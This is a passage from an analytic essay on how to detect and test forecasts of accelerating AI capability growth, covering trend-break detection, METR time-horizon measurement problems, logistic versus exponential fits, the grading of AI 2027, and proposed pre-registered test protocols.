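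The detection rule fits a line with one bend to the frontier models and estimates the date of the bend from the data. It reports an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeds the slope before it by a set factor. When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, the rule detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. After three months at the doubled rate, the frontier is only about 0.14 units above the old trend, which is the estimated gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

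Noise had the largest effect on how long it took to detect an acceleration. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

The rule also raised many false alarms. In simulations without acceleration, it reported acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period observed. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the rule caught every one, only about 23 per cent of its alarms would be real. The false alarms probably arise partly because the rule searches for the best-fitting date for the bend, so it can pick the date at which chance errors look most like a change. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it only to flag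 cases for further investigation.

Real data would add to the delay because outsiders see a model only after its release and then need time to evaluate it. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon and skips some models. It published a result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the day of release, but its result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 39 days after. If a company used a model internally for two months before releasing it, and evaluation took another month, a three-month statistical delay would become six months.

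Including unreleased models can also change the conclusion. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate. The internal models do not fit that reading. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9-fold because it included newer models not yet released.

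### The break of 2024

When Ho and colleagues applied their rule to real scores from 2023 onwards, it placed the bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below their threshold of 2, so the rule would not have flagged an acceleration. Including the sparser data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7.

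Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar result for the ECI. In data up to December 2025, the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the measures show strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. These results are not independent, because the measures cover many of the same models.

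Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, but the first one appeared in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend. The date of the bend is imprecise. A jump in scores could also shift it earlier, because a line with one bend cannot represent a jump and may steepen early to fit the higher scores that follow.

The rule can also mistake a jump for an acceleration until later data arrive. In the jump series of the invented table at the start, only the gain in year 3 is doubled. A forecaster who divides the average yearly gain since year 2 by the old rate gets 2 after one year, 1.5 after two and 1.3 after three.

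If reasoning models had caused only a one-time jump in the ECI in 2024, its growth should have returned to the earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Instead, the ECI rose by an average of 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's data. These data favour a lasting increase in the rate and show no sign of a second acceleration in public models as a whole.

METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has nearly doubled since October 2025 is compatible with this steady rate. METR studied one company, included unreleased models and used the company's own index. A company that starts behind the overall frontier can also progress faster than it for a while. But if other companies have sped up as Anthropic has, the public ECI should soon rise faster too.

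### How the start date changes the doubling time

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) is a revision based on more tasks. It gives three doubling times for the frontier, which differ only in the earliest release date of the models included. The last two columns below are calculated from these doubling times, starting from the revision's 320-minute time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
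|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

If horizons had always grown at the same rate, the start date would affect the estimated doubling time only by chance. The doubling time falls steadily, as it would if growth were accelerating, but the last row is based on few models. A forecaster who picks the start date after seeing the data can also make the change look larger than it is.

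The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. METR's older task suite gave doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024, and the new tasks alone shortened both by about a fifth. With the models unchanged, the new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another way the scale could create an apparent acceleration. METR assumes that multiplying a task's human time by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relation from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than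 raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The frontier crossed this easy stretch at about the time of the break. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about 60 minutes. Part of the speed-up in time horizons may therefore come from the scale. The scale is unlikely to explain all of the speed-up, because the ECI also shows a break and does not depend on how long tasks take humans. The horizon also kept growing quickly beyond the easy stretch, from 60 minutes to GPT-5's 214 minutes in less than six months. This implies a doubling every 89 days, but the estimate is rough because it uses only two models.

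### Too few long tasks

METR fits a curve to how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the model's horizon is the task length at which that curve reaches 50 per cent. METR (2026) explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that its calculation had mistakenly penalised steep curves. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to check it against. METR's correction on 3 March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones.

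This makes the acceleration slightly smaller. A cut of 20 per cent is about a third of a doubling, and the frontier's horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. Even the full cut would therefore lengthen the doubling time since 2024 by only about 6 per cent.

The larger problem is the shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the new suite take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR had timed people on just 5 of the 31, and the other times are estimates. The older suite had a similar gap at shorter lengths. The essay *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the frontier moved in 2025. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50 per cent, a sample of 14 gives a standard error of about 13 percentage points.

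With so few long tasks, results on easy tasks can distort the horizon estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its 50 per cent point towards longer tasks. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate dropped to about 7 hours.

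Claude Mythos Preview then reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, and METR warned that its suite could not measure longer horizons reliably. This ceiling hides both accelerations and slowdowns, because two models with true horizons of 20 and 200 hours could get similar results. METR (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated in its progress report for February.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none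 of the results useful. New tasks let METR measure more capable models, but they also make new results harder to compare with old ones, as the previous revision showed.

Progress on benchmark tasks may also be faster than progress on real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on internal research tasks. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. This is good evidence against applying those extrapolations directly to research work. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because the data cover only a few months and employees may give AI harder tasks as AI improves.

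### Exponential growth or an S-curve

An upward bend may also be the steep part of a curve that is about to flatten. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve progress was already slowing when the paper came out in February 2026.

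A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. In METR's older suite, which Ge and colleagues used, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. Their curve was therefore at about 100 minutes at its inflection in June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in their data, scored 289 minutes on the same suite, though with an uncertainty range of 110 to 1,268 minutes.

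The later readings come from the newer suite, which raised the measured horizon of o3 by 29 per cent and that of GPT-5 by 55 per cent. Raising the ceiling by the same percentages puts it at roughly 4.3 to 5.2 hours. Opus 4.6's reading of 12 hours is more than twice as high, and Mythos Preview's is at least three times as high. METR's most pessimistic adjustments would lower Opus 4.6's reading to just over 5 hours, so that reading alone is not enough to rule out that ceiling. Together, the two readings make it very unlikely that growth levelled off where the curve predicted.

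The logistic curve fitted the original data much more closely than METR's exponential, but the comparison favoured the logistic curve. Ge and colleagues measured errors in squared minutes, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in squared minutes, a 10-minute error counts the same whether it triples a 5-minute horizon or changes a 170-minute one by 6 per cent. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested it on the same models they had used to fit it.

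Their second model treats progress as a product of S-curves. Leaving out a constant, it is

horizon = base × (1 + γ × reasoning),

where base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve over time, and γ is the weight of reasoning. The estimated inflection is November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so the readings of early 2026 do not test it. The continued exponential growth that METR reported in November counts against it, although the change of tasks makes the comparison less certain.

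Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler product, in which k S-curves with evenly spaced inflections are multiplied. At first, all k factors grow exponentially, and the product grows at k times the rate of one factor. Each factor stops contributing to growth once it passes its inflection. With three factors, the product's growth rate falls from about three times that of a single factor to two times, then one, then almost zero. The product can look roughly exponential for a long time, but its percentage growth rate never rises, so it cannot explain the break of 2024.

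The "1 +" in the fitted model allows a temporary acceleration. While reasoning is weak, it adds almost nothing to the horizon. As reasoning improves, it raises the horizon's growth rate, and this effect ends once reasoning matures. In this model, further acceleration would require another technology. Ge and colleagues leave open whether to expect another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

METR has answered proposals of this kind in general terms, without mentioning Ge and colleagues. It sees no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing, and it warns that when the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, tiny differences can lead to wildly different ceilings. For example, suppose two logistic curves start at 1 and initially double every year, but have ceilings of 1,000 and 100,000. After five years they stand at 31 and 32, too close to distinguish with a measurement that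 may be off by a factor of two.

Ge and colleagues say they aim only to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Their case for fragility holds up better than their first curve does. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that no process can grow forever, but this general argument is of little use to a forecaster because it gives neither a date nor a level at which AI progress would slow.

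### Looking for a rising acceleration

In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposes looking for acceleration that is itself increasing. If C(t) is capability at time t, its first derivative is the rate of progress, its second is the acceleration, and its third is what Orban calls the jolt. He hypothesizes that the jolt in AI capabilities is positive over sustained periods.

A positive jolt is a weak test, because ordinary exponential growth passes it. If C = e^(kt) and k is positive, the third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is also positive. Orban acknowledges that a positive jolt does not guarantee shorter doubling times. He also defines a ratio that could be more useful:

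J = (third derivative × C)/(first derivative × second derivative).

J is exactly 1 for any exponential. When progress is speeding up, a value above 1 means acceleration is growing faster in percentage terms than capability. A test for J above 1 would therefore come closer to separating super-exponential growth from ordinary exponential growth than a test for a positive jolt.

Orban tested his detector only on simulated data. It found 95 per cent of the jolts at low noise and 85 per cent at high noise, with false-positive rates of 5 and 15 per cent. These rates are much better than those of Ho and colleagues, but the two simulations pose different problems, and Orban's did not require reconstructing capability from scattered benchmark scores. He acknowledges that the hypothesis still needs to be tested on real data.

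Such a test would be difficult because each further derivative magnifies the noise. The first derivative requires the difference between two measurements, the second requires the difference between two such differences, and so on. If measurements are Δ years apart and have independent errors with standard deviation s, the standard errors of the first three derivatives are √2 × s/Δ, √6 × s/Δ² and √20 × s/Δ³. The table applies these formulas to an invented index with s = 2 points.

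| Quantity | Error with quarterly data | Error with yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Rate (points per year) | 11 | 2.8 |
| Acceleration (points per year²) | 78 | 4.9 |
| Jolt (points per year³) | 572 | 8.9 |

Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year and a jolt of 15 then begins. With quarterly data, the error in measuring the jolt is almost 40 times as large as the jolt itself. Smoothing reduces the error but delays detection, because it combines measurements over a longer period. With yearly data the error is smaller than the jolt, but the calculation needs four measurements, which span three years. By then, the index would be rising by more than 80 points a year, and a forecaster would have noticed the change from the rate alone.

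## Testing a theory before the event

A theory meant to warn of an acceleration is of little use if people can test it only after the acceleration appears in the scores. Testing it earlier is hard, partly because the most important event, the automation of AI research, may happen only once. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days can check that figure by counting the wet days, but there is no similar set of cases for checking how likely the automation of AI research is to lead to an acceleration.

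### Why waiting is a weak test

Suppose one theory implies a 30 per cent chance of an acceleration within two years, and its rival implies 10 per cent. The probability of no acceleration is then 0.7 under the first theory and 0.9 under the rival. If none comes, the odds in favour of the first theory fall only to 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, of what they were, so someone who began with even odds would still give it a 44 per cent chance of being right. If each theory's probability stayed the same for every later two-year period, it would take about 44 years without an acceleration to change the odds by a factor of 256.

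Predictions about earlier steps can do the same much faster. If one theory gave twice the probability that the other did to each of eight independent outcomes, those outcomes together change the odds by a factor of 2⁸, which is also 256. But if the right theory gives each predicted outcome a probability of two thirds and its rival gives it one third, the right theory has only a 4 per cent chance of predicting all eight correctly. It will most likely predict five or six correctly, which changes the odds by a factor of 4 or 16. Eight predictions that all depend on how fast compute grows are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than one.

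Past technologies cannot supply the missing evidence, because none of them automated the research that improved them. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that economists designed Jones's model for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply the research input to AI by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also sets no limit on how many researchers can work in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that enough AI researchers could make almost unlimited progress instantly, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

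Measurements of the returns to research near the threshold of 1 are also too noisy to show reliably which side they fall on. Ho and Whitfill estimate that software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's compute spending grew 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. With a weight of two thirds on compute, research input grew about 3.2-fold, which gives returns of about 0.96 before allowing for compute bottlenecks. When they used the number of published papers as the input instead, their central estimates were above 1.

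If the estimate of 0.96 had a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the true value exceeds 1 would be about 45 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that it lies below 1, researchers would have to cut the standard error to about 0.024, which would take roughly 150 times as many independent observations. More data of the same kind would not remove the biases. For example, language models use techniques that came from computer vision, and neither measure of input counts that work. Ho and Whitfill think a broader measure would probably show slower growth in research input, and so higher returns.

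Most of the figures that could narrow the range are private, and those that companies publish can be interpreted in opposite ways. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe how some observers take the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software.

### When a warning or a pause changes the outcome

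Forecasting an acceleration can also affect whether it happens. Suppose forecasters issue ten warnings, each giving a 30 per cent chance of an acceleration, and governments respond to each one in a way that halves the risk. On average, 1.5 accelerations follow instead of 3, and the forecasters appear to have exaggerated. A warning can instead make an acceleration more likely if it persuades investors that a company is about to pull ahead.

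*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, shows how widely such forecasts can spread. In it, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Within weeks of publication, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website and members of the team had given talks at OpenAI. It would be very hard to tell whether the scenario sped up AI development or slowed it.

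Several pauses in AI training in 2026 changed the conditions that forecasts depended on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training its latest models in late September, and Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

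These decisions affect a forecast in different ways. A shelved release lowers the best public score but leaves the company with the model it has already built. A pause in training delays the next model. A halt to the use of AI agents would remove some of the labour from the research loop. A forecast should specify the activity and the length of time, for example that no leading developer stops training its most capable models for more than 30 days. If it said only "unless there is a pause", forecasters would argue afterwards about which of these decisions counted. If an index rises by 14 points a year, a three-month delay leaves it 3.5 points below the forecast, which is enough to make an accurate theory look wrong.

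The forecaster has to write such conditions down beforehand, because otherwise they could blame any failed prediction on a pause. The forecast also needs a condition about compute growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A safety pause could provide evidence about the research loop. If AI agents account for much of a company's speed, research that continues without them should slow sharply. But the comparison works only if the company stops using agents and keeps its staff, chips and training runs the same, and a safety pause would probably change some of those too.

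### What the record of forecasts has tested

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), converting each quantitative prediction into a pace, where 100 per cent means that events kept to the scenario's schedule. The overall pace was about 65 per cent. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

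The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which grew mostly on schedule, so AI Futures Project averaged by category. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent.

This grading mainly tests a forecast of levels, because the scenario's acceleration comes in 2027 and a forecaster who expected none could have made most of the same predictions for 2025. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place during 2027. That calculation assumes that the acceleration will come after the same amount of progress as in the scenario, but the 2025 scores could have been the same even if it never comes. The AI Futures Project doubts that data through 2026 will settle whether the takeoff begins in 2027.

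One graded quantity, the factor by which AI speeds up software research, does belong to the theory of acceleration. In the scenario, it reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026. It was behind schedule at the end of 2025, but mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of its value at the start of that year. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard the speedup is to measure than of whether the theory is right.

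The predictions for time horizons were ambiguous. Progress was 66 per cent as fast as the team's original graph showed, but that graph contained an error, and progress was 104 per cent as fast as the team's model actually implied. For the end of 2026, a central run of that model gives an 80 per cent time horizon of about three working weeks. A newer model from the same team, set to produce a takeoff at the same speed, gives about a year. These two versions of the scenario differ roughly 17-fold, so a single measured horizon could hardly refute the scenario.

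The blogger titotal examined the model behind these dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). In the super-exponential version, the 80 per cent time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each further doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The doublings never take more than 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever its starting value. One reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for an AI system that far outperforms human coders was still in 2026. The required horizon makes little difference either. One forecaster set it at 1.5 months of work and another at 10 years, but on this curve the horizon grows from the first to the second in less than eight months.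 If every doubling took 4.5 months, that would take more than two years.

This critique concerns a theory of acceleration, that every doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. It checks the theory's assumptions and its fit to past data but does not score any forecasts. Titotal's main complaint is that the 10 per cent figure had little empirical support and, in the original version, no range of uncertainty. A recent speed-up in time horizons would fit many other curves equally well. The complaint is justified, especially since Ord showed that measurements of one part of such a curve cannot settle how it continues.

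*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replies that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, defends detailed scenarios in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are valuable even when each one is unlikely. The dispute supports him, since titotal could not have found the weakness if the team had not published its assumptions and code.

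New data can also test the 10 per cent rule, though slowly. After 21 months, the rule implies six doublings, or a 64-fold rise, while a constant doubling time of 4.5 months implies a 26-fold rise. The two predictions differ by a factor of 2.5, only slightly more than METR's typical measurement error of a factor of two.

Tests of general forecasting skill provide less evidence about acceleration. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had been resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks.

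These were forecasts of levels, and a low forecast does not mean the forecaster missed an acceleration. Suppose a score of 50 has been rising by 20 points a year, but a forecaster believes the rate is 10 and predicts 70 after two years. If the score reaches 90, the forecast was far too low even though the rate never changed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey in which forecasters instead expected too much progress. It also points out that people can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far away, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to it. Benchmark forecasts therefore do little to distinguish between theories of what happens later.

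METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports an August 2025 survey on whether effective compute would grow by at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this acceleration a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. The threshold for growth is very demanding. If training compute grew 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold a year, effective compute grew about 6 million-fold over those six years. To match that in two years with training compute still growing 4.5-fold a year, developers would have to make algorithms about 550 times as efficient every year.

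The survey specifies a measure, a size and a period, so it forecasts an acceleration and not just a level. But the participants relied on their own judgement, so the outcome will test the forecasters rather than any particular theory. It will also not be a very strong test. If the acceleration does not happen, the odds between the two median forecasts will change by a factor of only 0.87.

The conditional questions come closer to testing a theory, because they connect a cause to the acceleration. If AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median superforecaster would raise the probability of a threefold acceleration from 8 to 18 per cent. The median expert would raise it only from 20 to 20.5 per cent. An indicator is useful only if the competing theories predict different results for it. Both groups thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench,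 a set of day-long research tasks, would be weak evidence, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

These medians come from just 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, so a few different answers could shift them. METR also found signs that participants had understood the concepts differently. Even a well-specified question can leave the outcome open to dispute, since here a hypothetical panel of experts would have to judge how much effective compute had grown.

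### Tests that researchers could run now

The easiest test uses old data. A researcher fits a theory to the data up to a chosen date, fixes every parameter, predicts the next year, and repeats this from later dates. The predictions should be more accurate than extrapolating a simple trend. A close fit to the earlier data is not enough, as the dispute over S-curves in time horizons showed.

Testing a theory on past data has two weaknesses. Researchers already know what happened, so they may unintentionally choose a theory that fits. They can reduce this risk by predicting data they have never seen, such as a company's internal index. The public data also contain only one clear break, in 2024, and reasoning models are the likely cause. A theory that predicted this break because AI was speeding up AI research would have the correct date but probably the wrong cause.

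Small optimisation tasks, such as the one in METR's NanoGPT study, can be repeated many times. Before testing each new model, researchers could publish a prediction of how much it will improve the same starting program. A theory of rising returns implies that each step in general capability adds more improvement than the last, while a theory in which easy improvements run out implies that gains soon level off during long runs.

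These tasks cover only part of the loop, because the agent finds more efficient ways to train a small model, but that model does not become the next agent. The experiment therefore measures how capability affects algorithmic progress on one task. It does not test whether that progress leads to agents that are better at AI research.

To test the middle of the loop, a company could run the randomised trial of labour and compute that Cunningham and colleagues suggest, or vary only compute budgets, as Ho and Whitfill propose. A more informative trial would have four groups of teams. The first would be left as it is, the second would get ten times as many AI agents, the third would get ten times as much compute for experiments, and the fourth would get both. The table shows the progress of the last three groups relative to the first, calculated from the formula with equal weights for labour and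 compute. In the second row, progress rises only with the square root of research effort because researchers duplicate one another's work.

| | Ten times the agents | Ten times the compute | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute are complements (σ = 0.5), no duplication | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10 |
| Labour and compute are moderate substitutes (σ = 1), heavy duplication | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

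A company that varied only one input at a time could not tell these cases apart. The last column separates them, which matters for forecasts because more chips would remove the bottleneck in the first row, while in the second the gains stay small even if the company adds both inputs. The design would also avoid the main weakness of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which rely on prices and staff numbers that the researchers could not control. It would not measure how quickly research gets harder as improvements accumulate, which would require the teams to keep working on the same system for many months.

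Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with all four combinations of old and new algorithms and data, then compare the results. Ho and Whitfill say that if data explained most of the gain, they might lower their estimate of the chance of a software intelligence explosion.

One commenter on the essay doubts that such experiments are the right approach and would rather study what prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data or its inability to keep learning. This could help predict when automation arrives, but not how much faster progress becomes afterwards, so forecasters need both kinds of study.

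### Whether small results carry over to the frontier

All these experiments are feasible because they are small, but their size is also the main reason to doubt them. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that is right, small experiments mostly find the less important improvements, and AI agents could look very productive in them while contributing little to the largest models.

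Researchers can check whether a result holds at larger scales by repeating the experiment at several model sizes. Suppose a set of improvements found by AI agents cuts training costs by 40 per cent in a small model, 30 per cent in one with ten times the compute and 20 per cent in one with a hundred times. If that pattern continued, the benefit would disappear at ten thousand times the small model's compute. If the saving stayed at 40 per cent in all three models, the result would be much more likely to hold at the frontier.

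This is still an extrapolation, and only a few companies have enough compute to check it with a frontier training run. Ho and Whitfill therefore do not expect experiments to settle the debate. A company could reduce the uncertainty by testing a few of its agents' improvements, chosen at random, in its next large run and publishing how much of the predicted saving appeared.

### A test protocol

The forecaster should publish the theory as code that anyone can run, with a range for every parameter and the data behind it. The error in the *AI 2027* graph shows why a graph alone is not enough. Each prediction also needs a measure, a deadline and an outside judge. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully self-improving by the end of 2027. Recording this in advance was useful, but two judges could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

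Each statement should also have a probability from a baseline that uses no information about causes. The baseline extends the past trend of each quantity or, if there is no series of past values, uses the average of earlier published estimates. Here is an invented example, registered in January 2027.

| Statement | Deadline | Theory | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a trial of two models, each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 12 per cent | June 2027 | 70% | 40% |
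| Ten times the AI agents, with the same chips for experiments, at least double a team's progress | December 2027 | 60% | 30% |
| The time from a model's first internal use to that of its successor falls by a quarter | June 2028 | 80% | 50% |
| The best ECI score rises at least twice as fast in 2027 and again in 2028 as in 2025–26 | December 2028 | 30% | 10% |

For each statement, the judge divides the probability the theory gave to the actual outcome by the probability the baseline gave it, then multiplies the results to get the theory's score. If the first three statements come true and the fourth does not, the score is 1.75 × 2 × 1.6 × 0.78, or about 4.4, so the theory gains support even though the acceleration has not arrived. If all four statements turn out false, the score is about 0.09, and the odds shift towards the baseline by a factor of about 11.

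This multiplication assumes that the statements are independent, but the first two both depend on how useful AI agents are. The forecaster can avoid this assumption by running the published code many times and counting how often each combination of outcomes occurs. The judge then uses the probability of the whole combination, calculated the same way for the forecast and the baseline.

The forecaster also has to state what would count as failure, for example a final score below 0.1. A rule could void the fourth statement if a leading developer stops training its most capable models for more than 30 days. The first two statements would remain valid because they compare teams within one company. Companies could give the judge confidential data and allow only the outcomes to be published.

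A forecaster who wants to change the theory after the first result can register a new version, which starts again with a score of 1. The judge keeps scoring the old version until its last deadline, so revising the theory doesn't erase an earlier failure.
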